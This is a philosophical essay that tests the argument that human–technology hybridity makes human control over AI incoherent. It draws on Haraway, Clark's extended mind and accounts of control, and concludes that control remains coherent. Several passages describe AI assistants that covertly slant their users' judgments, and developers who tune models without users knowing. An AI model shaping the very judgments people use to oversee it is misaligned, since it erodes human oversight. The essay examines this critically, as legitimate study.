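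Haraway also thinks that a boundary can be real even though people made it. Speaking to Gane about categories such as gender, she said that recognizing something as made doesn't mean it is made up. When he asked about merging human minds and bodies with information technology, she replied that of course there are barriers. She mostly agreed with the literary scholar Katherine Hayles that intelligent machines remain distinctively different from humans in their embodiment. In 2026, she told Laura Flanders & Friends that being a self means coming to a fuller "accountability for the way we're embedded in the world", so for her the self is still accountable while embedded in the world.

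The word "we" is the weak point of the passage. A woman who assembles chips in an Asian factory is not responsible for a missile in the way the general who ordered it is. Haraway is aware of the problem and asks elsewhere in the manifesto who counts as "us" in her own rhetoric. The same question applies to "human control over AI", which could mean control by a whole society or by a few employees of one company.

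### "Disturbingly lively"

Haraway can write about a grid of control and also say that machines do not dominate us if she means that people use machines to dominate other people. She says as much when she denies being a technological determinist and describes a system that depends on "structured relations among people". This was a reasonable account of most machines in 1985. A cruise missile, one of her examples, steered itself, but a person had chosen its target.

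Haraway's reassurance that machines do not threaten us is less convincing for an AI agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal, and it needs a new argument there. Such an agent may do harm that nobody chose, without having broken down in any ordinary sense. People who fear this are afraid of the agent itself rather than a general who commands it, and telling them that the machine is an aspect of their embodiment will not help them much. Haraway's points about power still apply, because companies decide to build these agents and profit from them.

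Haraway wrote in the manifesto, "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." With hindsight this looks like a forecast of AI agents. Gane asked whether it was a provocation or a serious claim about intelligent technologies whose agency rivals that of humans. She said it was both, but spent most of her answer on the inertness. The sentence was also a "grumpy remark" about her friends on the left, who in her view kept complaining about technology and missed the creative work people were doing with it.

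Her later writing about dogs may be more useful here, though she was not discussing AI. She told Gane how she trains with her dog Cayenne in a game with arbitrary rules. Each learns to pay attention to the other, and together they do something that neither could do alone. A dog is not an aspect of its trainer's embodiment, because it has wants of its own and can bite a stranger, so the trainer has to keep watching and correcting it. That relationship fits an AI agent better than "the machine is us" does, and it includes a fair amount of control. The comparison is limited, though, because people have had thousands of years to learn what dogs are likely to do and far less time with AI agents.

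El HuffPost's *Donna Haraway, filósofa* reports her most recent remarks on AI, from an interview she gave to *El País* in 2026. She said that AI "is not the devil" but a set of tools. She also said that it has attracted enormous amounts of capital for purposes that are not the best and does great environmental damage. She favours "slow AI", developed only as far as sustainable energy use, sustainable ecological relations and a creative reorganisation of work allow. Calling AI a set of tools groups it with the machines of 1985 and leaves out systems that act by themselves. But asking for slow AI makes sense only if people can decide how fast AI develops.

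## Clark: minds that include their tools

Clark makes the most literal of the three claims. He thinks a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs in the same sense that a brain does, whereas Verbeek holds that a scanner changes what parents have to decide, and Haraway called the machine an aspect of our embodiment. Clark first argued for his claim in an article with the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. Clark is listed first because he believed the thesis more firmly, according to a footnote.

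### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, where players steer falling shapes into slots. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to select the rotation button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place.

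Now suppose a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see only one difference between the implant and the button that could matter, which is that the implant is inside the skull, and they are asking whether that does matter. They conclude that if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this the parity principle. It rules out location as a test of what belongs to the mind, but it leaves open which jobs count as thinking.

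Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs can also extend outside the head. They compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

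Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. They reject the alternative, that he believed only that the notebook contained the address, because it adds a step about the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical to him from the skin inwards, who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and his belief differs from Otto's because their notebooks differ.

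Otto can lose his notebook, and he can't read it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory is not perfectly reliable either, because she sleeps, she may drink too much, and a surgeon could tamper with her brain. They allow that conscious experience, unlike memory, may depend only on what happens inside the head.

Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case for them:

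- He uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers call the requirement of past endorsement "arguable", because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They think the other three features certainly matter.

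### Natural-born cyborgs

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argues that human brains are built to incorporate tools, so everyone is to some degree like Otto, even people without his illness. The idea is already in his article with Chalmers, where they suggest that people use words somewhat as fish use swirls in the water. Fish swim efficiently partly by exploiting these swirls, including some that they make with their own tails. Similarly, a child grows up surrounded by language, and her brain develops in ways that rely on it. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper has learned to do some of the steps in her head and the rest on the page.

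In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark attribute our species' distinctive cognitive success to this capacity to build circuits that run through the world outside the head. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark again writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". If he is right, people have been cyborgs at least since they acquired language.

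Clark and Chalmers also reasoned that a person's standing beliefs are part of who she is, so if some of them lie outside her body, so does part of her. They described Otto as "a coupling of biological organism and external resources". In his 2003 book, Clark goes further and treats the self as a loose coalition of brain, body and technology, with no inner core that owns the rest. This version of his view is the most useful to the hybridity argument, because if an AI system could join the coalition, a person who tried to control that system would be trying to control part of herself. That sounds odd, but people speak sensibly of controlling their breathing or their temper.

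### The pencil and the mathematician

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. Menary's 2010 collection, also called *The Extended Mind*, includes both their case and Clark's reply. Adams and Aizawa open with a joke in which someone asks why the pencil thought that two plus two was four, and Clark answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse him of a fallacy, because an object can be causally connected to a mind, even closely and in both directions, without being part of it.

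The charge has some force against the 1998 article. Clark and Chalmers point out that if someone removes the external part of a coupled system, the person's performance drops, just as it would if she lost part of her brain. But a student's performance also drops when somebody switches off her reading lamp, which isn't part of her mind.

Clark replies that he never thought the pencil was thinking. A single brain cell doesn't think that two plus two is four either, but it is still part of something that does. On his account, coupling matters because it lets an object play a certain role, and that role makes the object part of the mind. This answers the joke and also suggests why the lamp isn't part of the student's mind. The lamp helps her see but, unlike Otto's notebook, holds no information that guides what its user does.

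But Clark then needs to say which roles count, and the two sides disagree about what thinking is. Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink on a page has meaning only by convention. Clark answers that someone can reason about two groups by picturing overlapping circles. The circles get their meaning from convention, yet the picturing happens in her head and is clearly part of her thinking. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa grant that cognition could extend beyond the skull, but deny that this possibility is the radical claim in dispute. They note that many philosophers already accept it because they define mental states by what the states do, not what they are made of. A critic can therefore accept that a mind could include a notebook and still doubt that any human mind does.

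Many who doubt that the mind is extended hold a weaker view called embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) explains that both camps think minds rely heavily on their surroundings, but only supporters of the extended mind count some of those surroundings as literal parts of the mind. On the embedded view, Otto's notebook helps him cope with a bad memory but isn't part of his mind. Clark objects in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups* that this more cautious view risks obscuring much that is valuable about such cases.

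The embedded view does not seem to obscure anything in Otto's case. Anyone who knows that he relies on the notebook can predict where he will walk, whether or not they count it as part of his mind. The two views differ more over how to treat him. If someone burns the notebook, then on the embedded view Otto has lost a possession he badly needed. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person.

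The hybridity argument depends on the stronger view, that tools are part of the mind, because its first premise is that technologies *constitute* people. If tools only support thinking, Clark's examples do not establish that premise. The problem with the letter to the city council would remain, however, because the woman's new belief about teenage loneliness is in her head on either view.

### Does an AI assistant meet the four conditions?

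In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably "fail on multiple counts" as part of anyone's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Suppose the woman who wrote the letter has since become such a person. She uses an AI assistant every day to help with her correspondence, answer questions about her health and remind her what she agreed with her builder. It saves notes from its conversations with her.

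She could easily meet the condition of constant use, but Clark and Chalmers would apply it separately to each kind of information. If she never discusses her builder without checking the assistant, its notes about him are good candidates for being part of her mind. The information it would have given her about her health is a much weaker candidate if she often answers questions on that subject without consulting it.

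Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, observes that always carrying a phone is different from having information easily available. Otto has his addresses wherever he takes his notebook, but a phone without a signal can reach almost nothing kept online. Smart quotes Clark's remark that nobody would credit him with knowing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because he had paid the instalments and found room for it in his garage.

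An AI assistant raises a further difficulty because it composes much of what it tells its user only when she asks, and it may compose something different tomorrow. It is therefore unclear what she believed before she asked. Otto's notebook, by contrast, contained the museum's address before he looked. A supporter of Clark could correctly reply that human memory also reconstructs what it recalls, but Inga's memory returns the same street each time, which is why we say she believed all along that the museum was there. The saved notes about the builder are more like Otto's notebook than the assistant's fresh answers are.

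People differ on automatic endorsement. In a later version of the conditions, which Smart reproduces, Clark says the user should not usually scrutinize the information critically, as she would another person's opinion, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. The woman read each suggestion before she kept it, so she gave it some scrutiny, though not much.

This condition conflicts with the usual advice to check what an AI system produces. A user who checks everything is treating the assistant as she would another person, and by Clark's standard it stays outside her mind. If she stops checking, it comes closer to being part of her mind, but she no longer oversees it in any useful sense. This trade-off is a reason to worry about losing control, but it doesn't suggest that the idea of control is confused, because a user who checks the assistant's output is exercising some control.

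The assistant most clearly fails the condition of past endorsement. Otto wrote down the address because he had already accepted it. The woman had never accepted the point about loneliness before it appeared on her screen, and nothing she had endorsed earlier put it there. A defender could drop this condition, since Clark and Chalmers are unsure of it. But then constant use, easy access and trust would be enough, and a devoted user would already believe whatever her assistant would tell her about Bolivian tax law, even if she had never thought about the subject.

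The company that provides the assistant can also change it without telling her. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) warn that a model could be tuned both to its user's whole history and to its developer's values and goals. They think she could not detect this unless the system were fully open-source, explainable and audited by people she could trust.

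Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe what somebody else had written in his notebook, and they gave no firm answer. They didn't think the possibility of tampering was an objection in itself, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. But surgeons don't routinely rewrite people's memories, whereas a company may revise its assistant whenever it likes, so a user may have learned to trust a version that has since changed. If the assistant still counted as part of her mind, Clark and Chalmers' remark about interference would apply, and a hidden change to it might be comparable to a hidden change to her. She would then have a stronger claim to control over the assistant than an ordinary customer has.

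### Between intended and extended

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that Clark's conditions suit notebooks better than generative AI, because those conditions assume that only the person contributes anything purposeful. A potter discovers the shape of a pot by working the clay, but the clay has no purpose of its own. With generative AI, they write, it is as if the clay had begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. A tool may then feel most like part of its user when it is steering her. They give the example of a smart racket that corrects a player's stroke so smoothly that she doesn't notice.

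Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call cognition *midtended* when a generative system's contributions become "constitutive of the intentional generation" of a product by a person, who keeps some sense of being its author. The term places such cases between intended creation, which comes from within a person, and extended creation, which also draws on material outside her. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) introduced the related term "midtention" in *Transforming Agency*.

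In their opening example, which involves no AI, someone at a conference is explaining what he thinks of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and can't find the word he wants. A colleague offers "abstruse". He uses it to finish his sentence and sincerely believes that Deleuze is abstruse, so the thought is now his even though the colleague supplied part of it.

Two scales describe how closely a system is involved. *Depth* concerns the size of the pieces that the person and the system exchange. At the shallow end is what Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call conversation, in which they exchange whole products, as when someone asks for an image and gets one back. Midtention is finer-grained, with the system supplying a word or a phrase while the person is still composing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also imagine deeper exchanges, with the nervous system. *Width* concerns how much the system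 takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. The assistant that completed the woman's sentences was a case of midtention. If she had asked a chatbot for the entire letter and then edited it, most of the work would have been conversation.

Musicians improvising together also work at this depth, so Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo find midtention closer to social life than to the use of a notebook. They do not call it social, because they think present AI systems are not autonomous agents. The output of these systems has the structure of purposeful work, which comes from human data and training, but in their view the systems have no purposes of their own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also find Verbeek's composite intentionality inadequate here, because generative AI is directed back at its user as well as at the world.

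They worry most about who will pay for that direction. In one of their scenarios, a diner can't decide on a wine, and the AI in her glasses whispers the name of a bottle that suits her taste and goes with her fish. The winery has bought a premium plan. Without the suggestion, she might have noticed that bottle on the list and picked it anyway, but she might equally have picked one of two others.

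The category fits the letter better than "tool" or "colleague" does, but it has two weaknesses. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the word "constitutive" in their definition, so Adams and Aizawa could ask them too why the system's words are part of the person's creative process and not just a cause of it. The definition also requires only that the person *feel* like an author to some extent, as the writers with slanted assistants did. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that a sense of authorship does not guarantee that the work is authentically the person's own.

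Even here, the person and the system remain two parties. The definition names them separately, with the system contributing and the person intending.

### A human at the centre

Clark makes a similar distinction in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), where he argues that people solve problems with whatever mix of resources takes the least effort, without favouring what is in the head over what is outside it. But something has to recruit those resources, and the obvious candidate is the brain. Clark admits it is ironic that he seems to give the brain a privileged role while arguing that the brain does not favour its own resources.

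Clark accepts much of that conclusion. He writes that it is mainly the biological organism that spins, selects or maintains the webs of support that become part of its own thinking. Human thinking is therefore "organism centered even if it is not organism bound". Similarly, a spider's web extends well beyond the spider, but the spider makes it and feeds from it.

Smart, Clowes and Clark came across the same issue when they built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. When someone asks a question, an app searches a database of 58 of his publications for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the reply. Although the model resembles Otto with his notebook, it doesn't decide to look anything up, as Otto does when he wants to go to the museum. It receives whatever the app has fetched. In the usual examples of extended minds, a particular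 individual starts the process and acts on the result. Smart and colleagues call the lack of such an individual the agency problem, and say they disagree among themselves about how much it matters.

By this test, the woman is like Otto when she decides to ask her assistant about her builder. She is less like him when it completes her sentences, because it offers text whenever she pauses. A person could even serve as one component of a machine's processing.

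Clark's view supports the hybridity argument less than his talk of coalitions suggests. Otto can still be a principal, because he wants to see the exhibition and his notebook has no wishes of its own. Counting the notebook as part of his mind doesn't change whose wish it helps fulfill. Someone who fully accepts the extended mind can therefore still identify a human for AI systems to answer to.

Clark qualifies his view. He calls the brain the essential core of individual human thinking "currently at least", and concedes in his notes that social groups, over long stretches of history, have spun much of the web that each person uses. He also doesn't believe in an inner executive who oversees everything a person thinks, so the human at the centre does not direct her own mind with a full view of it. His claim is about individuals, whereas Miłkowski and colleagues point out that research on *distributed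 cognition*, a related field, covers larger systems of people and artifacts, which may have several centres or none. A company in which AI agents pass most of the work to one another might be such a system, and Clark's account does not guarantee that a human organism will be at its centre.

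## Does being shaped by technology make people inseparable from it?

Even if technologies constitute human beings, the hybridity argument needs its second premise, that nothing is separable from what constitutes it. But writers on hybridity use "constitute" for several different relations, and in most of these the person and the machine remain two things. The argument has to show that no human is distinguishable from the AI, not just that the two would be hard to separate.

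### Four relations

The loosest of these relations is *being caused by* something. A scar caused by a kitchen knife remains after the knife is thrown away. The cause can also be remote. Verbeek borrows an example from Steven Dorrestijn, who studies how technologies influence behaviour. Spectacles helped the printing press succeed, because many people could not have read without them. A novelist with perfect eyesight therefore owes part of her living to spectacles, but that does not make her inseparable from them.

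A diver would drown without her air supply, but she and the tank are still two things, and she checks the gauge because she depends on it. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI become dependent in this way, which makes them vulnerable if the service becomes unavailable.

Having a technology as a part is a closer tie than being shaped by it. In the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers writes of his iPhone that "Parts of it have become parts of me." The philosopher Robert Rupert, a critic of this view, states it more exactly in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), as the claim that a person's mental states include elements of her surroundings "as wholes do their proper parts".

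Logicians who study parts and wholes usually accept that anything with a proper part, meaning a part that is not the whole thing, also has another part that does not overlap with it. So if Chalmers's phone is a proper part of him, there is also a rest of him that does not include the phone. The rest of him is separate from the phone, even though Chalmers as a whole is not, and can put it in a drawer. For Clark, the rest includes the living organism, which he puts at the centre of human thinking. People can also lose many of their parts and carry on, and Chalmers has presumably replaced that iPhone by now.

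Miłkowski and colleagues point out that some supporters of the extended mind make the broader claim that a person and her surroundings together form a hybrid system. On this view, the person and the tool are both parts of a larger system, rather than the tool being part of the person. Parts of one system can still be separate from each other, as the wheels of a bicycle are. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* applies a similar idea to students, and in its example the student may still set the goal and write the prompt.

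The remaining relation is *being defined by* one's relation to something, as a landlord is defined by having a tenant. Haraway makes a claim of this kind in *The Companion Species Manifesto*, her later book about dogs and people: "Beings do not preexist their relatings." The claim would be false of Haraway and her dog Cayenne, because she was already middle-aged when Cayenne was young. It is more plausible of dogs and humans as species, which have shaped each other for thousands of years.

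Of all the relations, the one between companion species sounds the most hostile to separateness, but it requires two parties. Haraway insists that "there have to be at least two to make one", and she objects to people who treat dogs as furry children, because "dogs are not about oneself". Landlords and tenants are also defined by their relation to each other, but they are still separate parties who can take each other to court.

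Verbeek mostly argues that technology causes changes in people and defines who they are, as when ultrasound makes a woman somebody who must decide about a diagnosis. He speaks of merging only for devices such as implants. Haraway argues that technology defines us, although her remark that the machine is "an aspect of our embodiment" sounds more like a claim that it is part of us. Clark does claim that technology is part of the person, and he takes for granted that it also changes people and that they depend on it. Of these four relations (causing, defining, depending and being a part), only the last prevents two things from being separate, and only when they are a whole and its own part. Premise 2 is therefore false of the relations that Verbeek and Haraway care about most. It is true of the relation Clark claims, but the rest of the person can still deal with the part.

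### Three slips

Premise 2 can still seem right because it is easy to reach by a faulty inference from something true. One such inference moves from technology in general to a particular AI system. Perhaps nobody could be recognisably human without some technology, but it does not follow that there is one technology that everybody needs, still less that it is a newly released language model.

People become hybrids with particular devices gradually, if at all. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* (Duus, Cooray and Page, 2018) studies the experiences of eight women in the United Kingdom with wearable activity trackers and describes hybridity as an ongoing process. An AI model that someone has never used can't meet Clark and Chalmers' conditions of constant use and trust. The paper also quotes Clark's advice to choose "our bio-technological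 unions very carefully", since in doing so we choose who we are. This is good advice, but only people who can examine a device and turn it down before adopting it can follow it.

Developers train AI models on what people write, but contributing to the data makes people a cause of the model rather than part of it. Someone whose old blog posts went into the training data is related to the model roughly as a farmer is to a meal that a stranger makes from the crop. Noller (2024) argues in *Extended human agency* that people are part of the system's processing because they contribute to the data, which would mean that everybody is already involved with AI. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to place AI in Ihde's alterity relation, where a technology appears as something other than the user.

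Another mistake is to infer that people are inseparable from a technology now because it shaped them in the past. A woman who learned arithmetic on an abacus may still add using the method she learned on it, decades after her mother gave it away.

Some philosophers would resist a sharp division between what formed a thing and what constitutes it. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* defends "diachronic constitution", the idea that constitution can stretch over time. A tune gives some sense of this, because its opening notes are part of it even though they have faded by the end. Perhaps the abacus is part of the woman's thinking in a similar way. If so, she is inseparable from having used it, as everyone is inseparable from their own past, but she can still campaign against abacuses in schools.

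Verbeek begins his 2013 text by saying that philosophers of technology have shown "we need to blur the boundaries" between people and artifacts, and by the next paragraph he says the boundary "does not exist". The second claim does not follow from the first, just as the lack of a single minute dividing day from night does not make noon the same as midnight. A cochlear implant may be a borderline case, neither clearly part of the person nor clearly separate from her. But such cases give us no reason to think that people are inseparable from a data centre in another country.

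The historian Andreas Malm objects to the same inference in writing about nature and society, in a 2018 book and in the article *Against Hybridism* (2019). Stamenkovic's review, also called *Against 'hybridism'* (2020), reports that Malm's main target is Bruno Latour, one of the thinkers Verbeek cites when arguing that boundaries need to be blurred. Malm accuses Latour's side of assuming that if two things are mixed, they are one thing. He argues that anyone who speaks of a mixture has already distinguished its ingredients, and that people who can't tell what society has added to nature can neither explain global warming nor stop it. A review in *Historical Materialism* quotes his demand to "pick the unities apart in their poles".

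Stamenkovic is not neutral about Latour, whose philosophical reputation he calls an imposture, and Latour's defenders would surely dispute the summary. Malm's point about mixtures holds whether or not he is fair to Latour. Gin and tonic mix completely, but a drink can still contain too much gin. Clark makes a similar point in a passage written with Robert Wilson and quoted in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, which describes the inner and outer contributions to hybrid thinking as typically "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated".

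The comparison with dusk also points to a problem, because twilight in Helsinki in June lasts from sunset to sunrise. If people came to do most of their thinking with an assistant finishing their sentences, most cases would be unclear, and knowing that clear ones exist would not help much.

### Parents, laws and languages

If premise 2 were true, it should hold for everything that makes people who they are, and technology is not the most obvious example. Greenwood argues in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* that the resources that matter most for thinking are those that "actually build brains". Children receive these one-to-one as they develop emotionally, through a two-way but unequal exchange. No chatbot has yet shaped anyone so thoroughly. Yet people can still defy or control the parents who helped build their brains, as when a teenager disobeys or a grown daughter has to take away her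 father's car keys.

Laws shape citizens too, and citizens can change them. Laws determine who is a citizen, when she becomes an adult and whom she may marry. In 1995, Irish voters removed the ban on divorce from their constitution. Many had grown up under the ban, and the same constitution gave them the power to vote on it. Languages shape speakers at least as deeply, and speakers revise them. When Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one in 1928, the reformers used Turkish to argue for the change.

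If people could not control what constitutes them, the daughter could not take the keys and the Irish could not have changed their constitution. Since these things happen, either Premise 2 is false or it uses "inseparable" in a sense that allows people to oppose or change what formed them.

A defender of the premise may answer that the rebels are still using what they were given. The daughter learned from her father that people should not endanger others on the road. That is true, and people usually revise things this way. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank but have to stand on the others while they do it.

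Verbeek similarly holds that technologies have helped to shape the frameworks people use to criticise technology, so nobody can judge it from outside. Following Foucault, he recommends a "limit attitude", which means going to the edge of one's situation and asking where a technology's influence comes from, what it does, and whether it could be different. He adds that giving up an external position "does not require us to give up all critical distance". The remaining distance is enough to judge a particular scanner or chatbot, though not all technology at once.

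### If people were always hybrids

Verbeek (2013) and Clark both say that people have always been entangled with technology. Anyone who uses their work to argue against human control over AI faces a dilemma. People who were already hybrids have driven trains for two centuries and run nuclear reactors for more than eighty years, and whoever makes the argument must decide whether those people controlled the machines.

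If people have controlled technologies that shaped them, hybridity alone doesn't make control over AI incoherent. A critic would need another objection, such as AI's speed or its ability to deceive, and those are reasons to call control difficult rather than incoherent.

If people shaped by technology have never controlled it, the argument applies to a steam engine as much as to AI. It also removes the distinction between keeping control and losing it, which people need. In April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl lost control of one reactor, while operators at other plants kept control of theirs. Someone who holds that no hybrid ever controlled anything has to describe both groups in the same way. She may have defined "control" so that only a being untouched by technology could have it, but neither AI safety researchers nor anyone at Chernobyl used the word in that sense.

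A critic could avoid the dilemma by dropping the claim that people have always been inseparable from technology and accepting Haraway's more recent date for the cyborg. But that would mean people once had control and lost it, so "loss of control" must make sense.

### A machine that shapes its judges

The best way out is to keep "always" and claim that AI is a new case because it helps form the judgments people use to assess it. A train does not change its driver's view of what speed is too fast. Older machines could mislead people about the machines' condition. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open, but the light did not change their view of whether the valve should be open. An AI assistant can change both what a person believes and what she would count as a mistake, as the slanted writing assistants did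 in the experiments on social media and the death penalty.

Noller makes a philosophical version of this argument. Systems such as neural networks find patterns in what people have said and done, and he writes that these patterns "can serve as concepts and, therefore, as reasons for action". If a hospital adopts an AI system that sorts patients into risk groups, its doctors may start to think in those groups and then use them to judge how well the system sorts. Noller concludes that, from the standpoint of human action, the distinction between human and machine matters less and less.

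This reply avoids two of the slips because it concerns a particular system that someone uses, not technology in general, and that system is still shaping her when she judges it. The reply also weakens the comparison with parents. Children judge their parents by standards the parents taught them, but they grow up, leave home and meet people whose parents taught them different standards. A user may keep an assistant for life, and one company can supply the same assistant to millions of people and revise it overnight.

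Even so, the reply does not show that a person and her assistant are inseparable. A defendant can bribe a judge only if the two are different people. Similarly, anyone who claims that an AI system has corrupted its user's judgment must distinguish the user from the system and have some idea of how she would have judged without its influence. Noller does not conclude that people and AI are inseparable either. He rejects the view that AI will merge with human intelligence, and he wants people to apply algorithms in ways that avoid bias, which they could not do without a standard independent of the system's output.

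The influence is also partial. The woman who wrote to her council got a belief about teenage loneliness from the assistant, but she learned to count without it, and it has not influenced a neighbour who has never used it and thinks the letter is wrong. The experimenters detected the assistants' influence by comparing people who had used a slanted assistant to write with people who had not.

That method would fail if everyone had grown up with the same assistant and used it for everything, because there would be no comparison group and a drift in everybody's standards might go unnoticed. The reply is strongest in this case, and people would be in a very bad position to oversee AI. But the company could still have changed the model on a Monday, and everyone's opinions could have moved by Friday, even if nobody could find out.

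So the reply supports only the claim that a judgment an AI system has helped to form is not an independent check on that system, which is narrower than premise 2. How much of a person's judgment this covers depends on which systems she uses, what she uses them for, and whether she still talks to people who use different systems or none.

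## What control requires of the person in control

The third premise of the hybridity argument is that control requires a controller separable from the thing under control. "Separable" has two possible meanings here. Two things are *separate in make-up* if neither is part of the other or formed by it. They are *separate in role* if they do different jobs, such as directing and being directed. A pianist who conducts a concerto from the keyboard is part of the group he directs, and years of playing with it may have formed his taste, but he is still separate from it in role because he gives the beat and the other players follow.

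Hybridity is a claim about what people are made of and what formed them, so premise 3 helps the argument only if control requires people to be separate from technology in their make-up. The main accounts of control in engineering, philosophy and AI research do not require this. Several do require the user to have a judgment that the AI system did not produce, and an AI system can take that away.

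### Thermostats and tempers

Engineers have the simplest account. A heating system has a *set point*, say 20 degrees, a *sensor* that measures the temperature of the room, and an *actuator*, the boiler, that can change it. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the set point and runs the boiler whenever the room is too cold. If r is the set point and y(t) is the reading at time t, the error is

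e(t) = r − y(t)

and the system controls the temperature if it keeps e(t) close to zero even when somebody opens a window. As Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) recount in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, researchers in cybernetics worked out principles of feedback in the 1940s and 1950s that still matter for human supervision of AI.

Feedback control needs a regulator and something to regulate, but both can be in the same body. In Clynes and Kline's original cyborg, the pump that regulated the astronaut's blood pressure was under his skin. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, discuss a real patient whose depression began in childhood and did not respond to drugs. Surgeons implanted a stimulator that reads the activity of brain regions associated with her symptoms and sends current into them when the activity crosses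 a threshold. Her depression and anxiety eased. The sensor and the actuator are inside her, and they regulate her own brain.

Feedback control requires a set point that does not follow the sensor reading. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat wrongly, so that its set point copies the reading. The difference between the two is then always zero, and the boiler never starts, even when the pipes freeze. The sensor, thermostat and boiler are as distinct as before, but the system has lost control because its set point now depends on the temperature it should regulate.

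A thermostat set to 20 degrees maintains a temperature that somebody chose, and human control over a machine requires people who can make such choices. A person can control even something that is part of her, as people do when they hold their temper. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates finds the phrase "master of himself" absurd, because the master would also be the servant. He concludes that it must mean a better part of the soul ruling a worse one.

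A defender of premise 3 could reply that these two parts of the soul are separate in make-up. But if having distinct parts is enough for separateness, a person and her implant are separate too, and the premise no longer excludes hybrids. Self-control also doesn't always need two parts, because a person can act now to control what he does later. Ulysses did this when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast, where he later struggled against the ropes.

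Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) discuss the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an unwilling drug addict in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*. She wants the drug but wishes that this desire did not move her to act. If she abstains, she has controlled a desire of her own. Pugh and colleagues add that brain stimulation might help someone like her, by strengthening her control over compulsive desires or by weakening those desires enough for her to reflect before she acts. A technology inside her head would then be part of how she controls herself.

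### Steering without a free hand

A person can also control something without being able to make it go any other way. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza imagine a learner driver who turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have steered the car to the right, but he didn't have to. She steered the car herself, and Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control*.

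Guidance control has two requirements. First, the process that leads to the action must be responsive to reasons, so that the learner would notice a good reason to act differently and would at least sometimes act on it. Second, the process must be her own, which means, roughly, that she has come to see herself as the source of what she does and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for it. She need not have built the process herself, since nobody builds her own character from nothing.

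Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account of control over machines on this theory. They explain the choice by contrasting two views of responsibility. Incompatibilists hold that people control their actions only if their decisions escape the causal influence of genes, brain, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists hold that people can be in control despite these influences. Anyone who reads premise 3 as requiring people to be separate from technology in their make-up is asking for something close to incompatibilist control, with technology added to the list of influences to escape. That is a serious position on free will, but it isn't specific to AI, because a person who fails this test with a chatbot also fails it with a bicycle.

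Still, Fischer and Ravizza care how a person came to be as she is. If a scientist secretly stimulates someone's brain to make her decide something, the process that produced the decision is not her own, even if the decision is sensible. So guidance control excludes some ways of being formed by technology. Learning to write with a word processor isn't one of them, because a person has years to notice what it does to her prose and take responsibility for the result.

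Critics rightly object that a clever manipulator could implant the sense of responsibility along with the decision. The slanted writing assistants suggest that a milder version of this happens in practice, because the writers who used them felt fully in control. So a person's sense that a judgment is her own is weak evidence that it is.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were trying to make sense of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once somebody has activated them. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) credit the phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group that began circulating papers about it in 2013. Many governments adopted it, partly because it let them avoid defining "autonomy".

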